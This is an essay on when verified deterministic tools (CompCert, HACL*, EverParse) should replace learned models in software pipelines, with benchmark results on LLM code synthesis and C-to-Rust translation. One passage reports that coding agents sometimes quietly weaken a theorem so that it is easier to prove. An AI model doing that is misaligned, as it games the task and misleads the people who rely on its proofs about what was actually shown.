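# When verified deterministic tools should replace learned models in software pipelines

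## Deterministic tools, verified tools and learned models

A software pipeline is the series of steps that turns a requirement into a program running on a machine. The earliest programmers did nearly all of it by hand, plugging in wires and later toggling in binary numbers. From the late 1950s, with languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL, they wrote text that people could read and left the machine instructions to a compiler. *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* (Loukides, 2024) uses Kevlin Henney's phrase "repository of determinism" for what this text became, the layer a programmer can read to find out exactly what the computer will do. This took a while, because early compilers had bugs and programmers went back to the assembly code when something made no sense.

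A compiler is a deterministic tool: it gives the same output for the same input and follows rules that people can read. Learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules, can now do much of the same work. Most of those in question here are large language models (LLMs), which produce text, including code. Where a wrong result is expensive, engineers have to decide which kind of program to trust with which step. (A related preference for limited systems goes by the name "tool AI" in debates about AI risk.)

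### One small function, from English to a running program

The obvious C code for the requirement "return the average of two whole numbers, rounded down" is `return (a + b) / 2;`, which is wrong because the sum can overflow, as Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022) explains. A 32-bit unsigned integer holds values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Adding 2,147,483,648 to itself exceeds that maximum by one, so the sum wraps round to zero and the code returns 0 instead of 2,147,483,648.

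The mistake arose in translating the English requirement into source code, because "average" means ordinary arithmetic but `+` performs 32-bit arithmetic. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes the same mistake in binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Jon Bentley had proved the program correct in a well-known textbook and then tested it. Bloch's own version was in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke someone's program, because the fault appears only in arrays of roughly a billion elements.

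Next the compiler turns source code into machine code. One way to fix the averaging function is to do the addition in 64 bits, which takes four instructions on a 64-bit Intel-style processor. Two copy the inputs and clear the upper half of each register, one adds, and one shifts the sum right by one binary digit, which halves it. The clearing is necessary because leftover digits in the upper halves would corrupt the sum.

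What the compiler must preserve at this step is the meaning of the source, whatever that meaning is. Given the faulty first version, a correct compiler has to produce machine code that returns zero for the awkward pair. The name for this property is semantic preservation, and Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states it exactly. Write $S \Downarrow B$ for "program S can run with observable behaviour B", where a behaviour records the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops, runs forever or goes wrong. Then a compiled program C preserves the source S if

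$$S \text{ safe} \Rightarrow (\forall B,\; C \Downarrow B \Rightarrow S \Downarrow B).$$

Under this definition, if the source program can never go wrong, everything the compiled program does is something the source allows. A program goes wrong when it performs an operation to which the language gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Where the source allows several behaviors, the compiler may pick one. For example, C permits several orders of evaluation.

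The hardware and the operating system perform the last step. The processor must carry out each instruction as its manual describes, and no tool earlier in the pipeline can compensate for a processor that does not.

### Code generators, proof checkers and language models

A code generator is similar to a compiler and writes source code from a more abstract description. For example, the extraction feature of Rocq (formerly Coq), a program for writing formal proofs, takes functions written in Rocq's own language and produces code in the programming language Caml.

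A proof checker needs a specification and a proof. A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do. For the averaging function, it could be that for all a and b from 0 to $2^{32}-1$, the result is $\lfloor (a+b)/2 \rfloor$, where + means addition of ordinary whole numbers. One of Microsoft's alternative versions, `(a & b) + (a ^ b) / 2`, meets this specification. The expression `a & b` keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and `a ^ b` keeps those that are 1 in only one of them, so a + b equals twice `a & b` plus `a ^ b`. Halving that sum and rounding down gives Microsoft's formula, which produces no intermediate result too big for 32 bits.

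The checker accepts such an argument, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the rules of logic, no matter who found the proof. The core of Lean, another widely used proof assistant, only checks finished proofs, so a bug in the much larger part of Lean that helps people write them cannot cause it to accept a false theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. For example, Lean would accept a proof that `(a + b) / 2` computes half of the wrapped sum, which is true but useless to anyone who wanted an average.

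Specifications also come in weaker forms. *The Specification Spectrum* ranks them from a vague prompt, through example-based tests and tests of general properties, up to types and full formal statements. Gaps are easy to miss, even in one of the paper's own examples. It tests a sorting function on thousands of random lists by checking that each element of the result is no larger than the next, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. A full specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

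Unlike all of these, an LLM generates text one token, or short string of characters, at a time. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. A sampling step then picks one and appends it, and this repeats until the model produces a special end token or the budget runs out. A setting called temperature controls how the sampling step picks. At zero, it always picks the most likely token. Higher values increase the chance of picking unlikely tokens, which is one reason the same prompt can produce different code.

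If the text so far ends in `return (a + b)`, the continuation `/ 2` will probably score well because programmers have written that line so often. No step in the loop checks what C does on overflow. Coding agents add steps around the loop, such as compiling the result, running tests and feeding the errors back in. Checks can also go inside the loop. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a method that rejects tokens which cannot lead to a well-typed program. This method would not reject the faulty average, because it is well typed.

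### Deterministic, tested, verified

Arguments about models and tools tend to confuse three properties. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* defines a program as deterministic if its output depends only on its input. A program is tested if someone has run it on some inputs and found the results acceptable. It is verified if a machine-checked proof shows that it meets a stated specification on every input the proof covers.

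The first averaging function is deterministic but unverified. Given an input that triggers its bug, it returns the same wrong zero every time. A few dozen ordinary tests would not expose the bug, and testing all $2^{64}$ input pairs at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

Deterministic tools can still have bugs after heavy testing. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026), in *XLA from the Trenches*, describe testing XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning programs. One pass through its test suite for Google's TPU chips runs well over a million tests. They then turned to fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes or wrong results. Fuzzing has led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs, with another 103 under review. They worried most about bugs that let a program compile and run to the end but return wrong numbers. Similar bugs occur in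 general-purpose compilers. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, found 66 bugs by fuzzing GCC and LLVM, the two most widely used C compilers. Of these, 30 were miscompilations, in which the compiler produces wrong code without reporting an error.

*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes an image editor that LLVM miscompiled. In 8-bit arithmetic, numbers run from −128 to 127, so negating −128 wraps round and gives −128 again. The editor relies on this to send the value −128 down a special path. LLVM rewrote the negation but kept a note that no wrapping could occur. The comparison meant to detect −128 therefore came out false, and the program returned the original picture as the darkened one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations that could plausibly affect Rust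 programs, but existing code seldom runs into them. Tan and colleagues built 13 real programs with buggy and repaired compilers, 552 combinations in all. The two results were identical byte for byte in 447 combinations, and they found no difference in behaviour in the other 105.

A language model can be tested without being deterministic or verified. Biagiola and colleagues ran six fairly small, older models ten times per setting because the output varied. The best of them, Qwen-2.5-32B, wrote TypeScript functions that compiled 98.1% of the time and passed all their tests 82.3% of the time. Current models do far better, but these results show that code that compiles may still not do its job.

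Tools that are not deterministic are routinely verified. Randomised quicksort sorts a list by picking an element at random, splitting the rest into smaller and larger elements, and repeating on each part. *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the result is right whatever the random choices. It also proves that sorting n distinct elements takes $2(n+1)H_n - 4n$ comparisons on average, where $H_n$ is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. For a thousand elements, that is about 10,986 comparisons.

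In randomized quicksort, randomness affects the steps but not the result. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) proves the correctness of programs whose output is itself random, so the specification is a probability distribution. Amazon Web Services runs these programs. Differential privacy means adding noise to published statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person, and flawed noise generators have leaked private data before.

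One of their building blocks repeats a trial that succeeds with probability t until the first failure, then returns the number of trials. It should return n with probability $(1-t)t^{n-1}$, so a deterministic version would be incorrect. The proof first shows that the probability of returning n is already correct if the loop is stopped after n+1 rounds, and then that running the loop longer doesn't change that probability.

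Even this proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for its guarantee to hold in practice, including the specification, the checker, the runtime and the model of the hardware. De Medeiros and colleagues can compile their code from Lean while adding only 57 lines of C++ to the trusted base, some of which read random bytes from the operating system. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that claims about the compiled program, rather than its source, also require trusting the compiler.

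### Proving the tool once, or checking each output

There are two ways to get a guarantee out of a proof, and they suit different tools. Write $S \approx C$ for "C preserves the meaning of S". Leroy calls a compiler verified if someone has proved that

$$\forall S, C:\quad \mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \Rightarrow S \approx C.$$

That single proof covers every program the compiler will ever compile. A verified tool is a compiler, code generator or other deterministic tool with a machine-checked proof of this kind. The definition allows the tool to give up and report an error, so, as Leroy points out, a compiler that always gives up would qualify.

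The other way is to leave the compiler unproved and check each result. A validator compares one source program with one compiled program and accepts or rejects the result. If someone has proved that the validator accepts only when $S \approx C$, the unproved compiler and the validator together are as trustworthy as a verified compiler. They produce a checked output, which is a single result that a checker has proved correct, regardless of who or what wrote it.

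CompCert, the C compiler whose proof Leroy reports, uses both methods. To decide which values can share the processor's few registers, it colours a graph so that no two connected points get the same colour. A good colouring is hard to find but easy to check, so unproved code searches for one, a small proved routine checks it, and compilation stops if the check fails.

A sound validator that checks each output must sometimes reject correct work, because no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they mean the same thing. The user then gets no result. The check also has to run on every output. In return, the engineer can accept output from any source, including a crude heuristic, a stranger or an LLM, if it passes the check.

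### Four places for a learned model

A model can write code at build time, when someone is making the software. It generates the averaging function from the English sentence, people and tools check the result, and after that ordinary fixed code runs. At Google, Cano and colleagues have teams of AI agents draft repairs to XLA itself, and a human maintainer must approve each one before it goes in.

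A model can also translate code, in which case the old program serves as the specification. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits had three leading models of the time translate a one-line C function that adds 1 to an integer. All three produced the same line of Python. Trail of Bits objects that this changed the meaning, because Python integers grow without limit while overflow of a signed integer in C is undefined. By Leroy's definition the translation is fine, because a C program that overflows a signed integer has already gone wrong. The objection holds only if other code depends on how a particular compiler handles the overflow, and Trail of Bits concedes that no translator could know that from the source. The unsigned average is a better test because C defines its wrapping exactly. A Python version that returns 2,147,483,648 where the C version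 returned zero fixes the bug but changes the meaning.

A model can produce the answers at run time, while people are using the software. For example, instead of running an averaging function, a program could send two numbers to a model on each call and use whatever it returns. This makes little sense for averages, but it is a natural choice for a job without an exact specification, such as deciding whether a customer's letter is a complaint. Earlier tests can estimate how often the model's answers are right, but they can't guarantee that the answer a particular customer gets is correct.

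A model can also search for proofs. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a researcher reports asking Claude Code, a coding agent, to prove one stage of a compiler correct. The agent produced about 7,800 lines in roughly four days, while a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. Rocq checked every step, so the proof's validity did not depend on the model's reliability. However, the post warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, so the model's reliability still mattered to what was proved.

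Engineers who agree on all of this still disagree about which of these jobs a model should do when a wrong result does real harm, and about what safeguards its output needs before people depend on it. Some would avoid models wherever a deterministic tool exists, while others would use them and rely on tests, on a proof checker, or on turning the model's work into fixed code before anyone uses it.

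## The case for using a deterministic tool wherever one exists

Engineers who would avoid models wherever a deterministic tool exists can take most of their argument from Trail of Bits. The firm was replying, in December 2025, to developers who expected that people would soon stop looking at code altogether. Those developers had an analogy. Forty years ago some programmers resisted C because it gave them less control than assembly language, and C won anyway. Trail of Bits thinks the analogy fails, for roughly these reasons:

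1. Whoever writes a compiler takes on an obligation to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. The compiler can pick registers and rearrange loops, but if it changes what a program does, that is a bug.
2. Programmers build large systems by combining small pieces, which works only if each piece keeps its meaning in combination. The moves from assembly to C and later to Python kept this property.
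3. Nobody takes on that obligation for an LLM. The input is usually English, and a request to fix "the authentication bug" leaves open which system the user has in mind and what would count as fixed. Even when the input is exact, nothing guarantees an exact translation.
4. Models should therefore connect components that someone has already verified, and should not write critical components themselves.

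Trail of Bits compares existing software modules to standard industrial parts. An engineer who needs a standard electric motor can buy one from any of a dozen manufacturers and know that it will bolt on. Similarly, a model adding a login page should plug in an existing authentication module instead of writing its own.

Trail of Bits finds coding assistants useful for boilerplate and debugging, as long as someone reviews the result as they would the work of a junior developer who has never seen the codebase. It also judged that, as of late 2025, models still made far more mistakes than people. That may stop being true, but the case for deterministic tools doesn't depend on it. Users know what a compiler should do with a program that nobody has written yet and can call any departure a bug, and a model's track record, however good, doesn't give them that.

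Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, reach a similar position from the study of safety-critical systems. They prefer "safe use of AI", where developers build a system that stays safe when the model is wrong, to "safe AI", where developers try to make the model itself trustworthy. They argue that testing alone can never justify confidence in a critical system, because engineers also need to know how it works and how it fails. Engineers can learn this about conventional software but mostly not about a neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating the network as an untrusted black box and checking its output from outside while the system is running.

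They argue that more training will not remove the need for outside checks, because an LLM has a huge number of defects, each very rare, and training will always miss some. Such a check can be much simpler than the model. If a model plans a fleet's deliveries, for example, a short ordinary program can confirm that no lorry has to be in two places at once, however the model arrived at the plan.

Trail of Bits focuses mostly on build time, while Bloomfield and Rushby focus mostly on run time. Both want trust in a system to be justified by something other than the model.

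### What CompCert's theorem promises

All this assumes that deterministic tools do what their makers promise, and ordinary compilers sometimes don't. CompCert comes with a proof that it does. Leroy's definitions of semantic preservation and of a verified compiler combine into a single statement:

$$\forall S, C:\quad \mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C)\ \wedge\ S \text{ safe} \;\Rightarrow\; (\forall B,\; C \Downarrow B \Rightarrow S \Downarrow B).$$

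If the source program can never go wrong and CompCert compiles it without reporting an error, then the compiled program can do only what the source program allows.

Leroy proved this indirectly, by first restricting both languages so that a program has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. He then only had to show that if S has a behaviour B that does not go wrong, C also has B, since C cannot have any other. This is much easier than a direct proof, because it can go through the source program one step at a time and show that the compiled code matches each step.

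The theorem is most useful when someone has already proved something about the source code. For example, if they have proved that the safe averaging function, `(a & b) + (a ^ b) / 2`, always returns the right average, then the machine code does too, with no further proof. The same is true of any other specification of a program's visible behavior.

The CompCert manual describes 15 passes, which translate the program into a lower-level form, speed it up, or both. Each has its own proof. If every pass preserves meaning, so does the whole chain. By contrast, 15 steps that are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will all be right only 86% of the time.

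The theorem covers a program's behaviour, but "behaviour" here excludes running time and memory use. That matters in cryptography, where an attacker can sometimes recover a secret by timing the program. Trail of Bits acknowledges that ordinary compilers have the same gap, and has extended LLVM to close it. About 10% of the compiler's algorithms have no proof, including the assembling and linking at the end. The preprocessing at the start has no mathematical specification against which to prove it correct.

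The theorem also does not cover source programs that can go wrong. *The structure of CompCert*, by AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler, gives the example of a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The compiled program might write into unused space and finish normally. It might overwrite the function's return address, after which anything could happen. Or CompCert might remove the write because it is useless. All of these outcomes are consistent with the theorem.

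Some companies still find CompCert's guarantee worth having. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert for a nuclear-energy project in November 2017, and Airbus uses it in Toulouse for undisclosed projects. They accept compiled code that runs about 10% slower than GCC's at its first optimisation level.

### The Csmith experiment

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested how much difference CompCert's correctness proof makes in practice. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and spent three years running those programs through five open-source compilers, five commercial ones and CompCert.

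The hard part is knowing what a random program should do. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by compiling each program with several compilers and comparing the results. Every program prints one number, calculated from the final values of its variables. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the majority usually shows which. The comparison only works if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, and the standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour that would spoil it. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these, for example by forcing array indices into bounds. A majority vote would also fail if several compilers shared a bug, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

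They reported 325 bugs, of which 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM:

| Compiler | Crashes | Wrong code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 50 | 29 | 79 |
| LLVM | 136 | 66 | 202 |

GCC's developers considered 25 of the bugs found in their compiler serious enough to delay a release. Each of the commercial compilers crashed and produced wrong code within a few hours of testing. Yang and colleagues did little more with those compilers because the vendors did not welcome the bug reports.

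They also found bugs in CompCert. Six were in the front end, in code that had no proof at the time. One of these compiled the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` as unsigned, which turns −1 into the largest possible number, so the comparison came out false when it should have been true. Two more bugs appeared when a function needed a block of memory whose size did not fit into the 16 bits that a PowerPC instruction has for it. CompCert's formal model of the processor omitted that limit. The assembler caught the mistake, so no wrong program resulted. They also found a handful of crashes.

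CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, where the optimiser rewrites the program, although they had found bugs in that stage of every other compiler they tested.

This is good evidence for choosing a verified tool over an unverified one, but weaker evidence for choosing a deterministic tool over a model, because all 11 compilers were deterministic and ten of them had no proof. Part of the gap may also come from CompCert attempting fewer optimisations, which leaves fewer places for bugs.

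The gap has since narrowed, at least on this test. Regehr, who helped create Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 without finding a problem, while GCC miscompiled one of them. In a second run of a million, he found no problems in CompCert, GCC or Clang (LLVM's C compiler). But passing such a test doesn't prove that a compiler is correct, and Ni and Li's fuzzing still found miscompilations in GCC and LLVM in 2025.

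### Verified cryptography in everyday software

Models can assemble verified components only if someone has built them, and cryptography has many. In *HACL\**, Bhargavan, Beurdouche and colleagues describe a library of encryption, hashing and signature algorithms written in F\*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, and compiled to readable C. They proved that each algorithm stays within its own memory and correctly implements a short specification based on the published standard. The proofs also cover protections against timing attacks.

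*Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) reviews nine years of this work at Microsoft Research, the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. About 17 of the algorithms in Mozilla's cryptographic library now come from HACL\*. The Linux kernel also uses code from the project, for reasons that support the case for verified tools.

In 2017, researchers published a faster version of Curve25519, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key. It used new Intel instructions for adding very large numbers. Mozilla and the developers of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, were interested until testing turned up several bugs. The Everest team then wrote its own version of the design and proved it correct. This version was faster than the original, and WireGuard's Jason Donenfeld adopted it for the Linux kernel. The proof made it possible to use an optimisation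 that had looked too risky.

Curve25519 uses numbers that are too big for one register. A program has to split each number across four or five machine words and carry digits between them, and it is easy to lose a carry. Fiat Crypto is a tool for this job. The cryptography company Cryspen (2023) lists it as a source of verified arithmetic in C, Rust and Go.

Python adopted HACL\* after a security hole in its code for SHA-3, a standard way of computing a short fingerprint of a file. *Replace built-in hashlib with verified implementations from HACL\** (msprotz, November 2022) proposed replacing Python's own fingerprinting code with the verified versions. A Python maintainer expected some extra maintenance but liked the idea of code that was very unlikely to cause the next security alert. Python added the first replacement on 7 February 2023. In a benchmark, it took 3,163 nanoseconds, compared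 with 5,057 for the old code.

Most Python users rarely run this code, because Python uses it only when OpenSSL, the usual cryptographic library, does not provide the algorithm. The same is true of the verified code that CPython's developers added in April 2025 for HMAC, a way of checking that nobody has altered a message. That October, CPython needed an update to fix a memory leak in HACL\*'s HMAC code. The library's proofs rule out buffer overflows and the use of memory after its release, but not memory leaks.

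In a more recent case, Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for the SHA-3 code in preview builds of Windows, and for ML-KEM, a newer method of agreeing on keys.

### How EverParse builds a parser with its proof

A parser converts incoming bytes into structured data, and it is often the first code to handle data from an attacker. Many formats are harder to parse safely because one field determines the length of another. In the TCP protocol, which carries most web traffic, the header contains a number that specifies how many bytes of options follow. A hand-written parser that uses this number without checking it can read past the end of the message.

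With EverParse, a programmer writes only a description of the format, in a language called 3D that looks much like C. Project Everest's documentation has this example:

```
entrypoint typedef struct _point {
  UINT16 x;
  UINT16 y;
} point;
```

A point is two unsigned 16-bit integers, so a valid message needs at least four bytes. EverParse turns the description into F\* code built from small parsers that its developers have already proved correct, such as one that reads a 16-bit integer and one that runs two parsers in a row. F\*'s type checker accepts a combination of these only if the combined parser matches the combined description.

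For 3D, the developers went further and proved correct an interpreter for the whole description language. Running the interpreter directly would be slow because it would consult the description again for every message. EverParse therefore carries out in advance every step that depends only on the format, leaving fast code for that format only. F\* then checks this code, using an automatic solver for most of the logic, and another program, KaRaMeL, translates it into C. The argument that KaRaMeL's translation is correct was made on paper and has not been checked by machine.

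The programmer gets two C files and never has to write a proof. According to Microsoft's *EverParse*, the proofs show that the parser never reads out of bounds and accepts exactly the messages that fit the description. Project Everest's *3d* adds that the parser never fetches the same memory twice. This matters when an attacker can also write to the memory that holds the message, such as memory shared with a hostile virtual machine. If the parser checked a length and then read it again, the attacker could change it in between.

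Ramananandro, one of EverParse's developers, says it was first used in Windows and Azure in 2019. According to the Everest team, it has checked the headers of every message passing through Azure's network virtualisation software, in both directions, since 2021. EverParse generates about 30,000 lines of C from about 5,000 lines of description, covering more than a hundred kinds of message, and nobody has ever had to patch the C by hand. The generated code stayed within the 2% slowdown that Microsoft's product teams would accept, and it was sometimes faster than the old code because it avoids copying data.

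### Few tasks, and exact input

Tools like these exist for very few jobs. Compilers, cryptography and parsers are unusual in that someone can write down exactly what the right answer is. Even in these areas, verification is slow. Cryspen thought that any modern cryptographic algorithm probably had a verified implementation, but often as research code with inconvenient interfaces and a specification in a language few programmers know. Project Everest set out to verify everything behind a secure web connection, but it never finished the proof for the handshake that opens the connection and did not attempt the web protocol on top.

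Exact specifications are also hard to get. For many of the Azure formats, the only specification was the behaviour of the old parser. Engineers had to read and test that code to learn what it accepted, then work out which of its quirks other software relied on. Most business software is even harder to specify, because it has no standard to consult and its requirements change every few months.

People who hold this view can accept nearly all of that, since their rule applies only where a tool exists. They can add that the few jobs covered are important. The Everest team similarly argues that a proof doesn't have to cover a whole system to be worth having, because removing one class of security hole from one exposed component is already useful. Exact input may also be getting easier to write. The team has built AI agents that help write 3D descriptions and use automatically generated test messages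 to correct them. A person checking the agents' work can then read a short description instead of a lot of C.

Under Trail of Bits's proposal, a model would still write the code that connects the components. A proof about a component usually assumes that the calling code uses it correctly, for example by passing a buffer of the right length. The Everest team could not assume this of ordinary C programmers, so it turned many such assumptions into checks that run on every call. The same checks would catch some of a model's mistakes, but they would not catch a missing call to the authentication module on one page of a website, because the module would never run there.

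Bloomfield and Rushby face the same difficulty at run time. To check a car's vision system, a guard has to identify what is in front of the car, which conventional programs do poorly. They therefore allow guards that use AI, as long as these differ from the model they are checking. For general-purpose LLM agents that write software or deal with customers, they admit that even specifying a correct result is hard. Conventional software can still limit what such an agent can access, but it can't check whether the agent gave a customer the right answer.

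## The case for letting a learned model do the work

A rule that applies only where a deterministic tool exists leaves out most software. No compiler turns "let customers change their delivery address" into a program, because the sentence doesn't specify what should happen to an order that is already on the van. A programmer fills such gaps by asking someone or guessing what people usually want, and a model can do much the same. So for most tasks the alternative to a model is a person, whose work is not deterministic and is rarely proved correct. People who favour models add that models improve every few months, while a code generator improves only when somebody writes more rules for it.

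When Vivek Haldar compared LLMs to compilers, readers kept objecting that compilers are deterministic. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. An operating system switches between threads at unpredictable moments, and a cache holds different data from one run to the next, yet programmers get dependable results from both. Haldar thinks they can do the same with models by using clear specifications, tests and human review. Programming suits this approach because anyone can run the code and see whether it works.

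Haldar bases this on *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a classic paper on computer networks. The paper uses the example of copying a file between two machines over a network that may corrupt the data. The receiving machine calculates a checksum of the finished copy, compares it with the original's, and requests the file again if they differ. This works even on a bad network, as long as the check almost never passes a corrupted copy.

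A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the check. Suppose a model gets a task right with probability p on each attempt, and the check passes all correct work but also passes wrong work with probability q. If attempts are independent and the programmer keeps trying until one passes, the chance that the accepted result is wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose a model is correct 80% of the time, and a check accepts every correct result and 5% of wrong ones. About 1.2% of accepted results are then wrong. A better model that is correct 95% of the time reduces that to 0.26%. Keeping the old model and improving the check so that it accepts only 0.1% of wrong results reduces it to 0.025%. A good checksum accepts a tiny fraction of wrong results. Tests usually accept a larger fraction, and nobody knows how large it is.

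### Four models against a classical synthesis tool

In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues ran models and a deterministic tool on the same tasks. They work on a method in which a programmer starts from a formal specification and refines it into a program in small steps, proving each one. To find the largest element of an array, for example, the programmer adds a loop and then a branch inside it. This leaves small gaps in the program, each with an exact statement of what holds before it and what must hold after it. One gap covers the case where element j is larger than element i, the largest so far, and the code `i = j` fills it.

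The researchers collected 57 such gaps from 15 methods, ranging from textbook algorithms to a simplified bank-account program. The deterministic tool uses a solver to search for an expression that provably fits. It ran once on each gap because it always gives the same answer. Four models, the newest versions at the time, tried each gap ten times, and KeY, a Java verifier, checked their answers.

| | Proved correct | Correct, but KeY could not prove it | Wrong code | No code |
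|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 1.8% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 3.0% | 23.0% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.9% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.4% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 21.8% |
| Classical tool | 10.5% | 0% | 0% | 89.5% |

Claude was right in 80.70% of runs, counting the code that KeY could not prove. All of that code came from one method, factorial, where the models called a recursive helper function that KeY can't reason about automatically.

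The classical tool filled six gaps out of 57. It does not support array changes or method calls, so it could not attempt most of the others. The comparison therefore mainly measures how many tasks each approach can attempt. That still counts in the models' favor, because Kodetzki and colleagues know of no classical tool that can generate arbitrary Java statements for this method. But on the six tasks it could do, the classical tool matched Gemini and Grok, which were each right in all 60 runs, and did better than Claude, which was right in only 50, so an engineer with both approaches available would lose nothing by trying the classical tool first.

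The repeated runs are a problem for Haldar's argument. Claude got 37 tasks right in all ten runs and eight tasks wrong in all ten. If every run had had an independent 79% chance of success, only about five tasks would have succeeded every time, and almost certainly none would have failed every time. So retrying does little for a task that is beyond the model, and it does harm when the check is weak. If a model always gets a task wrong and each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing the tests, ten attempts give a 40% chance that wrong code gets through. KeY accepts only code it can prove meets the specification, so the wrong code in Karlsruhe only wasted time.

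Combining the two approaches may work better than using either alone. *Large Language Model Enabled Program Synthesis* (Li, 2025) found, in experiments with older models, that a model asked once for a complete program solved only about half of a standard set of synthesis problems. Its wrong answers still contained useful fragments, so Li counted how often each construct appeared in them and had a classical search try the common ones first. This solved more problems than the model alone and beat the best existing solvers. A similar system translated C routines for numerical arrays into a specialised language, and 99% of its results on real-world code passed an equivalence check.

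### Translating C to Rust

Old C code is a harder test, because people want to translate it into a safer language without changing what it does. Wallach (2026) reports in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory mistakes in C or C++. Rust runs at a similar speed, and its compiler rejects code that could make such mistakes, except in blocks that the programmer marks `unsafe`. Wallach runs TRACTOR, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA to automate translation from C to Rust. DARPA wants the translated code to look like the work of a skilled Rust developer.

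The tool c2rust already translates C to Rust deterministically. Wallach shows its output for a tiny C program that greets the person named on the command line. The translation is more than 30 lines long, calls C's own printing function from an `unsafe` block, and crashes if the user gives no name, as the original does. A hand-written Rust version takes a few lines and, if the user gives no name, prints a greeting with an empty one. Both translations are acceptable under Leroy's definition of semantic preservation, because a C program that prints a missing string has already gone wrong. But c2rust's version has none of the safety that was the reason for moving to Rust.

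Wallach also gave Google's Gemini a C program that checks a password. The program copies whatever the user types into an eight-byte buffer, and a long input overwrites the variable that records success. Gemini's translation compares the two strings directly and has no buffer to overflow. Even the correct password, `s3cr8tpw`, overflows the C buffer by one byte, because C adds a terminating zero. C doesn't define what happens after an overflow, so a translation could do anything when the user types the right password and still preserve the program's meaning. Gemini wrote the program that the programmer presumably intended. No rule about preserving the meaning of C would have produced it, which makes this a strong small example in favor of models.

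TRACTOR started in June 2025 with six teams, some relying mostly on machine learning and others on programming-language theory. Wallach thought it was too early to name winners. Intel has since published results for its own translator in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). The translator uses an LLM because, according to the paper, no deterministic tool translates general C code into safe Rust. But the model has very little freedom. Ordinary software decides which function or data structure to translate next, what context the model sees, and where the result goes. A line at the top of every file forbids `unsafe` code, so the Rust compiler rejects any translation that contains it. The software then connects the new Rust to the remaining C, tests the combined program, and has the model start that piece again if a test fails.

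The programme's second set of test projects contains 80 C programs of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen for their awkward use of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Intel's tool produced translations that passed every test for 73 projects when it got no feedback from the tests, and for 75 when it did. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 63 and 70. Some projects have only one test, so passing every test can be very weak evidence that a translation is correct.

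Arvinte and Cornelius also translated a much larger program, a command-line tool built on the libgit2 library, and deliberately left out its existing tests. The translation turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled with no `unsafe` code. The help command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The translated code compared two objects' memory addresses in one place instead of their contents, and the model had left several file-handling functions as empty stubs. A developer working with a coding agent fixed these problems in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model fees. The program then ran the official benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on the one repository they checked.

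Intel's translation cost an average of 55 cents for each of about 4,600 functions and other pieces, or a little over two cents per line. Wallach cites an industry estimate of a trillion dollars to rewrite a billion lines by hand, which is $1,000 per line. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody has shown that Intel's version behaves like the original outside the commands Intel ran. Still, the difference would pay for a lot of checking.

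Other results also depend heavily on feedback. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) translated 2,653 C programs to Rust with six models. The best model, the now old GPT-4o, succeeded on 54% at first and on 80% after repeated repairs. Some kinds of vulnerability survived translation.

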